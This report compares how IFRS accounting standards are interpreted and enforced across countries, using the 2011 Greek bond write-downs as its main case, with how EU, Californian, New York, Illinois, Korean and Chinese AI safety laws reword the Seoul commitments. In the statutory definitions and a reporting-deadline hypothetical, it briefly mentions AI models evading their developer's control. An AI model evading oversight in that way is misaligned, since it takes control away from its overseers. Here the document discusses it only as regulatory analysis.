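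In January 2010, for example, the Committee gave full guidance on dividends that a company issues as more of its own shares. When all shareholders receive these shares in proportion to their holdings, the Committee explained, nobody's economic position changes, so an investor should not record revenue. A September 2012 decision about leases gave only partial guidance, because it left companies to judge the period over which to depreciate the asset.

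| | 2002–2006 | 2007–2012 | 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions analysed | 88 | 76 | 114 |
| No guidance | 52% | 41% | 15% |
| Partial guidance | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| Full guidance | 43% | 46% | 77% |
| Average length in words | 157 | 257 | 471 |
| Guidance introduced with the word "clear" | 21 of 42 | 1 of 45 | 1 of 97 |

In 2019, the last year of the study, all 23 decisions included explanatory material, so the Committee had largely stopped turning questions away without an answer before the Foundation made the Committee's answers binding in 2020.

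The Committee has almost stopped calling standards "clear", a change connected with the dispute over errors. If it called a standard clear, an enforcer could more easily conclude that companies that had read it differently were wrong, and might treat them more severely. After 2006 the Committee preferred phrases such as "the standard provides an adequate basis", which let a company change its method with less embarrassment.

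Ramassa and Quagli interpret the pattern as a search for legitimacy. The IASB is a private body with no democratic mandate, and its constituents had complained for years about unhelpful answers, so the Committee gave them more of the guidance they wanted without formally becoming a rule-maker. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. The Committee's membership, staff and comment period all changed over the same years, and the IASB completed several big projects that may have given the Committee firmer standards to work from. Also, one person did the main sorting, and separating partial from full guidance takes some judgement. That objection applies less to the counts of words and of the term "clear".

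The study measured what the Committee wrote, but did not examine whether companies or enforcers in different countries then behaved more alike. Longer and more definite answers should make consistent behavior easier, but a company can still misunderstand a 500-word explanation or decide that its own facts are different.

### What the Committee cannot do

The Committee cannot inspect a company's accounts, demand its documents, order a correction or impose a fine. It also cannot overrule a national enforcer. A company that loses an argument with its securities regulator cannot appeal to the Committee, and a regulator does not have to answer to the Committee if it treats a company leniently. Under the IFRS Foundation's rules, members of regulatory bodies may attend the Committee's meetings only as observers.

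Its answers are also general. The Committee rules on a set of facts described to it, and leaves the company, the auditor and the enforcer to decide whether a real contract matches that description. Some variation will remain even among companies that follow the standards correctly. The CESR, BUSINESSEUROPE and FEE paper says that consistent application "does not always mean identical application".

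The Committee leaves some questions unanswered. In May 2016 it agreed that companies often struggle to decide when a modified loan or other financial asset counts as a new one, but it found the subject too broad to resolve efficiently and did not pursue it. It declines other questions because they do not have a widespread effect. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, gives the example of an April 2024 decision about extra payments to people who sell a business and stay on to work for the buyer. That decision contained no explanatory material. In both cases, the countries that use IFRS had to keep working out their own answers.

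National bodies can also decide how far to apply the Committee's reading in rules they control. The British Treasury reviews new agenda decisions to see whether to adapt them in the public sector's accounting manual. In its 2026 review, *IFRS Interpretations Committee update*, the Treasury expected to adapt neither of the two most recent decisions.

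## How national enforcers still applied the same accounting standards differently

The Interpretations Committee explains what an accounting standard means, but national authorities decide whether a company has followed it. The best-known strain on this arrangement came in 2011, when European banks and insurers had to report their losses on Greek government bonds as of 30 June. They were all applying the same standard, but some reported a loss of about a fifth, others about half, and a few charged nothing against profit.

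### What the standard required

The standard was IAS 39, most of which the IASB has since replaced with IFRS 9. Under IAS 39, the accounting treatment of a bond depended on what its owner meant to do with it. A bank that planned to keep a bond until Greece repaid it could carry it at amortised cost, roughly the price paid, adjusted gradually towards the amount due at the end. A bond the bank might sell was "available for sale" and appeared on the balance sheet at fair value, normally the market price. Even then, everyday price changes did not affect reported profit. A loss reduced profit only when the bond was "impaired".

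Under IAS 39, impairment required objective evidence of a loss event. *Impairments of Greek Government Bonds under IAS 39 and IFRS 9* (Gebhardt, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, lists the standard's examples, including serious financial difficulty of the borrower, a missed payment, and a concession that the lender would not otherwise consider. The event also had to reduce the payments the lender could expect by an amount the lender could estimate reliably. A lower credit rating or a fall in the bond's price did not count as evidence on its own.

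The test was strict because regulators had been worried about banks booking losses too early. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, ordered SunTrust Banks to cut its reserves for bad loans. The SEC was concerned that managers could use such reserves to steer reported profits. But banks can also cite a strict test to justify booking losses late.

The size of the loss on an impaired bond depended on the bond's category. For a bond at amortised cost, the loss was the difference between its book value and the present value of the payments the bank's managers estimated it would still receive, discounted at the bond's original interest rate. For an available-for-sale bond, the loss was the difference between its cost and its current fair value, so it depended on the market's estimate instead of the managers'.

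Gebhardt follows a Greek bond with a face value of €1,000 and an original interest rate of 6 per cent. On 30 June 2011 it traded at 50.63 per cent of face value.

| Way of measuring the loss | Loss |
|---|---|
| Apply the 21 per cent from the July 2011 rescue plan | €210 |
| Use the market price on 30 June | €494 |
| Expect €500 in a year's time, discounted at 6 per cent | €528 |

If the bond was available for sale and had an active market, the bank could use only the market price. If the bank was holding the bond to maturity, either of the other two figures might be defensible, depending on what the bank's managers expected Greece to pay.

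The 21 per cent came from a plan that European leaders put forward on 21 July 2011, three weeks after the accounting date. Under the plan, private lenders would voluntarily swap their bonds for ones with later repayment dates. The swap would cost them 21 per cent in present value if they discounted the new payments at 9 per cent a year. A higher discount rate makes distant payments worth less today, so this apparently official figure depended on the rate assumed.

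### A fifth or a half

Commerzbank of Germany wrote down its available-for-sale Greek bonds by 51 per cent and those it planned to hold to maturity by 21 per cent. IAS 39 therefore allowed one bank to report very different losses on similar bonds. BNP Paribas and the insurer CNP Assurances, both French, wrote theirs down by 21 per cent. BNP argued that too few people were trading Greek bonds for market prices to represent fair value, and both companies pointed to their auditors' involvement, according to *European banks criticised over Greek writedowns*, an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer.

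On 4 August the IASB's chairman, Hans Hoogervorst, wrote to ESMA to complain that some companies were measuring losses on available-for-sale bonds by the effect of the proposed restructuring on future payments, although IAS 39 called for market prices. Others were relying on their own valuation models. Hoogervorst named no company or country. The IASB does not normally comment on how companies apply its standards, but The Accountant reported that he justified the exception by citing the "visibly inconsistent application". ESMA replied that it was investigating, but that enforcing the rules was up to national authorities.

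In *Sovereign Debt in IFRS Financial Statements*, published on 25 November 2011, ESMA reviewed the half-year accounts of 53 financial institutions. Of the 34 with available-for-sale bonds, 20 valued them using quoted prices from an active market, which accountants call level 1. Three used level 2, a model based on market data for similar instruments, and four used level 3, which allows inputs that nobody outside the bank can observe. Another three recorded a fall in value but no impairment, which kept the loss out of profit. ESMA could not identify the method used by the remaining four.

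The results were closer for bonds held to maturity. Ten of the 23 institutions with such bonds took 21 per cent off the face value. Some discounted at the original interest rate, as IAS 39 required, and calculated losses of between 17 and 23 per cent. Others used the discount rate from the July plan.

ESMA then took the view that the banks had objective evidence of impairment on 30 June, because Greece was in serious financial difficulty and the bonds had lost value, and that the July plan confirmed this. Gebhardt's later analysis also relies on the plan. Greece was still paying every creditor in June and had the support of the other euro countries, so without the plan a bank could have reasonably argued that no loss event had yet occurred.

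Some of the disagreements were about what IAS 39 meant. Two institutions had declined to join the July plan and recorded no impairment. ESMA answered that the duty to record a loss did not depend on joining. Some banks also recorded no loss on bonds maturing after July 2020 because the plan did not cover them. ESMA answered that the risk of default belongs to the borrower, not to a particular bond. These disagreements were about meaning because both answers would also apply to other banks and other governments in trouble.

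BNP's argument about thin trading is harder to classify, because whether a market is "active" depends partly on how the word is defined and partly on how many people were buying and selling. ESMA obtained trading data from the Bank of Greece and concluded that the market was active for some Greek bonds, while banks could judge it inactive for others. A bank could therefore have been right to ignore quoted prices for some bonds but not for others. For bonds without an active market, ESMA expected banks to use level 2 measurement, which still draws on market data.

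The case is better evidence about banks than about their regulators, because ESMA's figures cover the whole sample and do not show whether, for example, the French authority accepted a treatment that the German one would have rejected. The case does show that companies published incompatible figures even though they shared a text, a standard-setter and an interpretations committee, and that no European body could correct them directly. ESMA described its opinion only as "an element" for national authorities to consider in their enforcement decisions.

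### Why the year-end accounts agreed more

ESMA repeated the exercise with the accounts for the end of 2011. It examined 42 institutions (21 banks, five insurers and 16 groups that did both) that together held about €80 billion of Greek bonds. It found good consistency in the size of the losses, after significant variation in June, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Publishes Review Of Accounting Treatment Of Greek Sovereign Debt* (2012).

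ESMA's opinion may deserve the credit. ESMA published it five weeks before the year-end, addressed the points on which banks had differed, and told companies and auditors that the same considerations might apply to their annual accounts. National enforcers had also worked through the technical questions together beforehand.

But the facts had become much clearer by then. On 26 October 2011 European leaders replaced the July plan with one that asked private lenders to accept a 50 per cent cut in the face value of their bonds. Banks could no longer cite an official plan that implied a loss of only a fifth, and nobody could seriously maintain that Greece would repay in full. Even banks that still disagreed about the details of IAS 39 would have reported large losses. Annual accounts also rely less on estimates than half-year ones, as ESMA had noted when it was willing to accept the 21 per cent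 shortcut for some June accounts.

ESMA's review contains a rough way to separate the two explanations. In 2011 ESMA had asked for consistent measurement and fuller disclosure, and the October plan made only consistent measurement easier. If coordination had been the main cause of the improvement, disclosure should have improved noticeably too. But disclosure in the year-end accounts still fell short. Companies did not say enough about the size of their holdings, when the bonds fell due or how they had valued them, and they were vague about derivatives that might offset the losses.

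The comparison is imperfect because the two samples differed and auditors may have cared more about a billion-euro loss than about a footnote. It still suggests that the facts did more than coordination to make the accounting consistent. That is discouraging for AI regulators, because European leaders settled most of the argument about Greek bonds by announcing a number, and no one is likely to announce how dangerous a model is. It might take an accident to make that similarly clear.

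### One exchange, two readings

The final Greek deal raised a purer question of interpretation. Under the terms announced on 21 February 2012, lenders gave up 53.5 per cent of the face value of their old bonds. They received short-dated securities from the European rescue fund for another 15 per cent, and 20 new Greek bonds maturing over 11 to 30 years for the remaining 31.5 per cent. They also received securities that would pay out if the Greek economy grew enough.

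Accountants agreed about the first two parts but not about the 31.5 per cent. On one reading, the old bonds had ceased to exist, so a bank should remove them from its books ("derecognise" them) and record the new ones at fair value. On the other, the new bonds were the old ones with altered terms, so the bank would keep its existing asset and adjust its value. Every lender received the same package, so differences in the facts could not explain the disagreement.

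ESMA set out the competing arguments in a letter of 17 April 2012, which the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2012) reproduces. IAS 39 required companies to derecognise an asset when their contractual rights to its payments "expire", but did not define that word. One view was that the rights had expired because Greece no longer owed the old payments. Another was that they had continued in a new form, since otherwise the new bonds would be a gift from the Greek government. IAS 39 also provided for derecognition when a company "transfers" an asset. Some accountants thought that handing a bond back to its issuer was a transfer, while others thought that a transfer needed a third party. Still others thought that the standard did not cover exchanges from the lender's side, so companies should use a rule from elsewhere.

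ESMA found strong arguments for derecognition but feared that enforcers would struggle to impose it on a company that preferred the alternative, because the standard did not explicitly require derecognition.

In May 2012 the Committee tentatively declined to take up the question, but explained in its decision that banks should derecognise the old bonds entirely. According to IAS Plus' *ESMA comment letter regarding the IFRS Interpretations Committee's agenda decision on GGBs* (2012), ESMA then published its original request to underline its point. ESMA replied to the Committee on 26 July in *The IFRS Interpretations Committee's tentative agenda decision on IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2012). It welcomed the speed of the answer and agreed with it, but objected to the refusal to do more. European enforcers were seeing varied treatment of ordinary loan restructurings, which were becoming more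 common. ESMA argued that the differences might be trivial for each loan but could be material across a bank's whole portfolio.

A single interpreter thus settled the accounting for one famous transaction within about a month of ESMA's request, but it did not answer the general question the transaction had raised. In 2016 it again declined to answer that question.

### The American assessment

The SEC had its own reason to ask whether countries applied IFRS consistently, since it was considering bringing the standards into the American system. Its staff published their final report on 13 July 2012, less than two weeks before ESMA's review of the year-end accounts.

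A November 2011 SEC staff paper examined the accounts of 183 large companies based in 22 countries. The staff found that the accounts generally appeared to comply with IFRS, but companies applied the standards differently, which made the accounts harder to compare across countries and industries. Some of the variation came from options in the standards, and some from companies' failure to explain what they had done. In their July 2012 report, the staff therefore listed reducing this variation among the improvements they wanted, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation Trustees respond to SEC staff IFRS report*.

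The staff also concluded that the Interpretations Committee should do more about problems that arise under existing standards and give "timely, authoritative guidance", in the words of the Journal of Accountancy. This criticism was fair in 2012, since the Committee had not yet begun to answer most questions in full.

The IFRS Foundation's trustees first responded in *Response to US SEC publication of staff report on IFRS* (2012), which stressed the challenges of moving a large economy to new standards. Their chairman, Michel Prada, observed that other countries had overcome them. On 22 October, the IFRS Foundation (2012) published a longer staff analysis that accepted some criticisms and disputed others. It also described how the trustees had tightened their oversight of the IASB's procedures and increased their contact with the Interpretations Committee. The trustees' own review of the Committee,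 finished that May, had recommended that it respond to a wider range of questions.

The exchange was partly about who pays for an international interpreter. The SEC staff noted that seven large accounting firms were expected to supply about a quarter of the Foundation's 2012 funding, although these firms audit the companies whose accounts the standards govern. The staff also counted fewer than 30 contributing countries. The Foundation counted 69 because it included all 27 EU members, whose money comes through the European Commission, and 19 countries that pay royalties. It pointed out that the United States was expected to contribute £1.3 million that year, when its share by economic size would have been over £4 million. The SEC staff's complaint shows how easily the funding of a body that interprets rules for many governments can become an argument against following it.

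### National habits and local incentives

The Greek case involved an emergency. Academic studies have looked at whether companies in different countries apply IFRS differently in ordinary years.

Kvaal and Nobes (2010), in *International differences in IFRS policy choice*, examined the annual reports of the leading listed companies in the five largest stock markets that use IFRS. They looked at 16 matters on which the standards gave companies a choice, such as how to lay out certain statements, and found that the choices differed by country. Where IFRS allowed it, companies tended to keep doing what their national rules had previously required or encouraged. These national patterns persisted in the accounts for 2008 and 2009, although some companies had changed individual policies by then.

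The finding partly resembles the "homeward trend" among judges who read the international sales convention through their own law, but the companies were choosing among options that the standards openly offered. A French company and a British company that pick different permitted layouts can agree completely about what the standard means. Kvaal and Nobes therefore show that national habits persist under a common text, but not that enforcers read the text differently. Habit may well have more influence where a rule leaves room for judgement without listing the options, though their method could not test that.

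In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013), Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found that when countries made IFRS compulsory, the shares that became easier to trade were concentrated in five European countries that had also strengthened enforcement at about the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Earlier research had treated the improvement as a benefit of better accounting. Countries that adopted IFRS without substantial changes in enforcement showed little benefit, even if their legal systems were strong. Companies that experienced the new enforcement without switching to IFRS at the same time showed an improvement similar to that in the five countries.

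This is good evidence that a shared text does little by itself, but it is indirect evidence about how enforcers interpret that text, because the study measured how easily investors could trade shares and not what the companies' accounts contained. More active enforcers could make accounts more reliable within each country and still disagree with their neighbours about what a standard requires.

The accounting scholar Ray Ball had predicted something like this result in 2006, shortly after Europe's switch. Ball argued that accounting standards require judgement at almost every step, and that the managers and auditors who exercise it respond to incentives, which depend on local courts, politics and how companies raise money. Enforcers face local pressures too. Common standards change few of these influences, so Ball expected practice to differ between countries. He warned that uniform standards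 could hide the differences from investors who assumed that the same label meant the same quality.

An earlier study by Ball, Ashok Robin and Joanna Shuang Wu (2003) supports the argument. It covered Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose accounting standards drew heavily on British, American and international models. Companies there were still slow to report bad news, much like companies in countries with very different standards. Ball, Robin and Wu attributed this to weaker incentives, such as the low risk of a shareholder lawsuit.

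Incentives may also explain what happened in 2011. Gebhardt stresses that impairments do not result from applying a standard mechanically, because the people who decide on them have their own interests. A bank short of capital is better off recognising a 21 per cent loss than a 51 per cent loss. But this explanation applies to individual banks as much as to countries, and Ball's argument does not justify dismissing the text of the standard. Where IAS 39 left no choice of discount rate, for instance, an enforcer had a definite requirement to hold a bank to. Safety frameworks contain few such requirements, so incentives can probably influence how developers and authorities interpret them even more.

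### When a jurisdiction changes the text

Countries can also openly adopt only part of a common standard. By 2018, 144 jurisdictions required IFRS for all or most companies, according to *Determinants of de jure adoption of international financial reporting standards*, but each decided for itself how fully to adopt them.

The EU made the most prominent exception in November 2004, a few weeks before IFRS became compulsory for its listed companies. It adopted IAS 39 without two sets of provisions, an omission known as the carve-out. One omitted provision let companies measure their own debts at fair value. Banking supervisors disliked it because a company in trouble could book a profit as its debts lost value. The IASB narrowed this option in 2005, and the EU then accepted the narrower version.

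The second omission, which is still in effect, concerns hedge accounting. This lets a bank match gains on a hedge against losses on the item it protects, so that its profit does not swing from year to year. Banks fund much of their lending with current accounts, which customers can empty at any time but usually leave alone for years. IAS 39 restricts hedge accounting for such deposits, and the EU removed some of these restrictions after several banks objected. A bank in the EU can therefore follow the rules in force there and still break IAS 39 as the IASB wrote it. Few banks use the exception, but it remains available because IFRS 9 lets companies keep using IAS 39's hedging rules.

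The carve-out changes the wording of the standards, which has consequences abroad. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their IFRS accounts with American rules, but only for accounts that follow the standards as issued by the IASB.

The carve-out did not affect the Greek write-downs, because it left the impairment rules unchanged, but a smaller difference between the IASB's standards and the EU's was relevant to them. The IASB had issued a new standard on fair value, IFRS 13, in May 2011, but the EU had not yet adopted it when ESMA gave its opinion that November. ESMA could therefore only suggest that IFRS 13 might be relevant to deciding whether a market was active. Even jurisdictions that intend to keep the same text can spend months or years applying different versions of it.

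### How enforcers compare their decisions

A company with shares listed in both Paris and New York gives one set of accounts to two regulators, much as an AI developer gives one safety framework to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. The SEC and CESR, ESMA's predecessor, published a joint work plan on 2 August 2006 to address this. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2006), its aims included fully considering each other's positions and "the avoidance of conflicting regulatory decisions".

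Under the US-EU work plan, SEC staff would keep reviewing the IFRS accounts of foreign companies listed in America, and European regulators would keep reviewing the American-style accounts of American companies listed in Europe. The two sides would then tell each other which areas raised questions about consistent application, according to Finextra's *US and EU regulators publish accounting work plan*. Neither side promised to follow the other. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, and the EU commissioner Charlie McCreevy agreed only that regulators should "seriously endeavor to avoid conflicting conclusions", according to the SEC.

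In 2007 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of markets regulators, opened a confidential database where members can record their decisions on IFRS and look up those of others. In 2013 IOSCO and the IFRS Foundation agreed on procedures for passing on problems that regulators found with the standards. Like the 2006 plan, these arrangements help a regulator learn that another has already faced a question, but each regulator can still answer it differently.

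National enforcers coordinate most closely in Europe. Under ESMA's guidelines, they submit emerging issues and decisions to a shared database and discuss difficult cases in a working group, sometimes before the national authority has decided. Enforcers "should take account of" the outcome when they rule on similar cases. By the end of 2025 the database held 1,501 decisions and 840 emerging issues, according to ESMA's *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026). ESMA regularly publishes a small selection of decisions (eight in the 2025 selection) so that companies can see which treatments enforcers have accepted or rejected.

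The working group brings together 36 enforcers from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In 2025 it held seven regular meetings. Members submitted 40 decisions, of which the group discussed 12. It also discussed 21 emerging issues, down from 41 the year before. ESMA attributes the fall partly to the maturity of IFRS, since enforcers had already dealt with many of the questions, and partly to new sustainability reporting rules that occupied the same staff. Only the first explanation is encouraging, and ESMA does not say how much each contributed.

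Enforcement still varies widely between countries. National authorities examined the accounts of 628 companies in 2025, or 16 per cent of those using IFRS. They took action in 41 per cent of their reviews of published accounts. The table covers the seven countries that completed more than 30 such reviews.

| Country | Companies reviewed | Companies facing action | Share | Immediate correction required |
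|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 60 | 50 | 83% | 0 |
| Poland | 56 | 38 | 68% | 1 |
| Germany | 52 | 27 | 52% | 11 |
| Sweden | 65 | 29 | 45% | 1 |
| Italy | 47 | 10 | 21% | 5 |
| Bulgaria | 40 | 7 | 18% | 0 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 5 | 16% | 0 |

The figures do not show that France reads the standards more strictly than the Netherlands. Enforcers choose many companies because they look risky, so one country may have picked worse accounts. Enforcers also review accounts differently. All 40 Bulgarian reviews were limited to particular topics and used only published information, whereas most French reviews covered the entire accounts and involved questions to the company or its auditor. ESMA warns that legal powers differ and that some kinds of action are unavailable or unused in certain countries. That may explain why Germany required 11 companies to publish a correction at once, while France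 let all 50 correct the problem in later accounts.

Most of the actions also concerned missing or vague disclosures, and only 36 per cent involved the figures or how the company presented them. ESMA does not report how often two national enforcers reached different conclusions about the same paragraph of a standard, so there is no public measure of how far their readings differ after two decades of shared rules.

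Enforcers still find questions they cannot settle among themselves, and ESMA refers these to the IASB or the Interpretations Committee. In April 2026, ESMA asked the Committee how companies that lease out equipment should estimate its residual value, which determines how much depreciation they charge each year.

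## How one set of AI promises turned into different legal wording

Accounting enforcers disagree even when they apply the same paragraphs, and AI authorities have much less text in common. The Seoul commitments gave companies in many countries a single text, but no legislature copied it into law unchanged. Drafters in the EU, California, New York and Illinois rewrote the ideas, sometimes borrowing from each other. If two of these authorities reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, it will often be because their laws are worded differently.

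### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

All the later texts keep the Seoul commitments' idea of a framework with thresholds. They differ in how they treat the commitments' two strong words, "intolerable" and "adequately", and the promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

The EU's version stays closest to a standard that the model itself has to meet. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), replaces "intolerable" with the opposite test: the purpose of a signatory's framework is to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable". The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to describe and justify its criteria, sort risks into tiers and set out the safeguards each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing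 models have reached. If it cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

The Code also requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art". A framework that satisfied the AI Office in 2026 could therefore fall short in 2027, even if unchanged, because other companies had found better methods. The three state laws instead require only that a developer describe how it incorporates official standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

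The Code's recitals call for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation" and say that signatories should read the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. The Office can therefore shape the meaning of the text it enforces. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes that EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. But the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Office could still find that a signatory that followed every measure had breached the Act.

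California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, including reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The Seoul wording on adequacy survives, but the verb "describes" weakens it. A developer has to explain how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law does not separately require them to be adequate. The law also omits the promise to stop, so a developer has a legal duty in California to halt a dangerous model only if it has written such a promise into its own framework.

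New York's law covers the same ten topics, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck suspects that using "handles" instead of California's "approaches" makes no practical difference, or at most suggests that New York expects more about operations. That seems right, but the words "in detail" are more likely to matter, and METR reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework.

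Suppose a framework's only sentence on cybersecurity says that the company restricts access to unreleased models and reviews its controls regularly. That sentence arguably describes an approach, but it hardly describes in detail how the company handles the problem. New York could reject the framework and California accept it, even if officials in both states understood its words in the same way. Illinois, which passed its law after New York, returned to California's term, "approaches".

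### Which models and which risks

The EU covers more models than the American states do. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations and, as METR notes, exempt one above the threshold. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and don't let officials designate a model below it.

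A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European rules but none of the state ones. The states also count later training, so a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. Developers often don't disclose these figures, so the true counts may well be higher.

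The states apply most framework duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, but in California and Illinois the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

Europe and the states also define the danger differently. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "systemic risk" stems from the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and the definition doesn't specify a number of victims.

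California's law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* and the Illinois General Assembly's Act repeat this definition nearly word for word.

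These differences come from the wording, so goodwill among officials would not remove them. For example, the Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A model that could sway millions of voters would belong in a European risk assessment, but California's definition covers it only if the manipulation also involves damage on the required scale and one of the three kinds of conduct.

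| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Risk | "Systemic risk": significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed number of victims | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
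| Incident | "Serious incident": death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident": one of four listed events | The same four events | The same four events |
| Normal deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
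| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | As in California, but in detail | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |

The last row covers two kinds of check. According to METR, a signatory of the Code should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for its most capable ones. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or, according to CSIS, if the signatory cannot find adequate experts. These evaluators examine what the model can do, while the Illinois auditor examines whether the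 company followed the Act and its own framework, so a report written for one purpose will not serve the other.

California and New York require neither. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a third-party requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's legislators removed a similar one from RAISE. Given that history, a court would struggle to read "using third parties" as an obligation to use any.

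### When the clock starts

Section 15(c) of the Illinois Act requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it took place. METR also gives the limit as 72 hours, but CSIS gives it as 15 days. CSIS may have been working from an earlier draft, since its analysis ran only through June 2026 and the governor signed the bill on 6 July.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. California counts 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, the 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. According to City & State (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely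 happened, but the legislature's leaders persuaded her to drop both.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that it has probably lost control of a model and that someone has been injured as a result. Its engineers confirm this on 12 June. In Illinois the report is due on 4 June. In California it is due on 16 June if the developer "discovered" the incident when it first had good evidence, and on 27 June if discovery means confirmation. A developer in New York might argue that the word "or" lets it wait for its own determination and report by 15 June. That argument is weak because it would let a developer avoid the reasonable-belief test by investigating slowly. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving out "determination".

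The gap between 72 hours and 15 days is a difference in wording. Two judges could also disagree about the meaning of "discovering". Whether the evidence on 1 June was strong enough for a reasonable belief is a judgement about facts, and officials could disagree about it even in New York and Illinois, where that part of the test is the same.

Several other terms are similarly open to interpretation. If a model carries out forty small cyberattacks that each cause $50 million in damage, the total is $2 billion, but officials would have to decide whether the attacks were a "single incident". In Europe, Article 3 requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both "serious and irreversible". METR and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) both omit "irreversible" when they summarise the Code's two-day deadline, but that word could decide a case. A power cut that engineers repair overnight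 is reversible in an obvious sense, though the patients it harmed may not recover. ALLAI adds that the Code's duty also covers disruptions that a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing, which brings the European trigger closer to New York's than to California's.

### The Korean and Chinese texts

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, turns part of the Seoul commitments into law. Article 32 covers systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold set by decree, currently the American figure of 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not define severe risk by a number of casualties, and Article 32 sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an incident.

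The Korean Act's term "high-impact AI" could also confuse European readers. It covers systems in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending, whereas the EU uses "high-impact capabilities" for those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A modest program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-impact in Korea, while European law would put it in a separate "high-risk" category with different duties. Readers who compare the two laws in English translation could mistake this difference in wording for a disagreement about how dangerous such systems are.

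China has issued guidance on frontier risks but has no statute like California's. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among AI's risks. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is closer to the Seoul text. It proposes "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Neither document carries a penalty, so a Chinese official's reading of them would matter mainly as a hint of what regulators expect.

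### Stolen weights and nobody hurt

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is why most safety frameworks treat theft as a serious danger. Suppose hackers copy the weights of a frontier model that is on sale in Europe and all three states. The developer discovers the theft on 1 March 2027, and nobody has yet been harmed.

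The EU Code treats the removal of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer that has signed the Code must report it to the AI Office within five days. The developer must then send another report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to METR, these reports must include a root cause analysis.

The duty to report is less clear for a developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta. The AI Act requires it to report "serious incidents", but the definition in Article 3 lists harms and does not mention cybersecurity breaches. CSIS includes breaches in its summary of the Act's definition, although they come from the Code. The Commission could argue that stolen weights are "serious harm to property", but the developer would reply that it still has its own copy. The Commission could also require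 a non-signatory's alternative way of complying to include a similar reporting rule. Until it does, only signatories have a clear duty to report such a theft.

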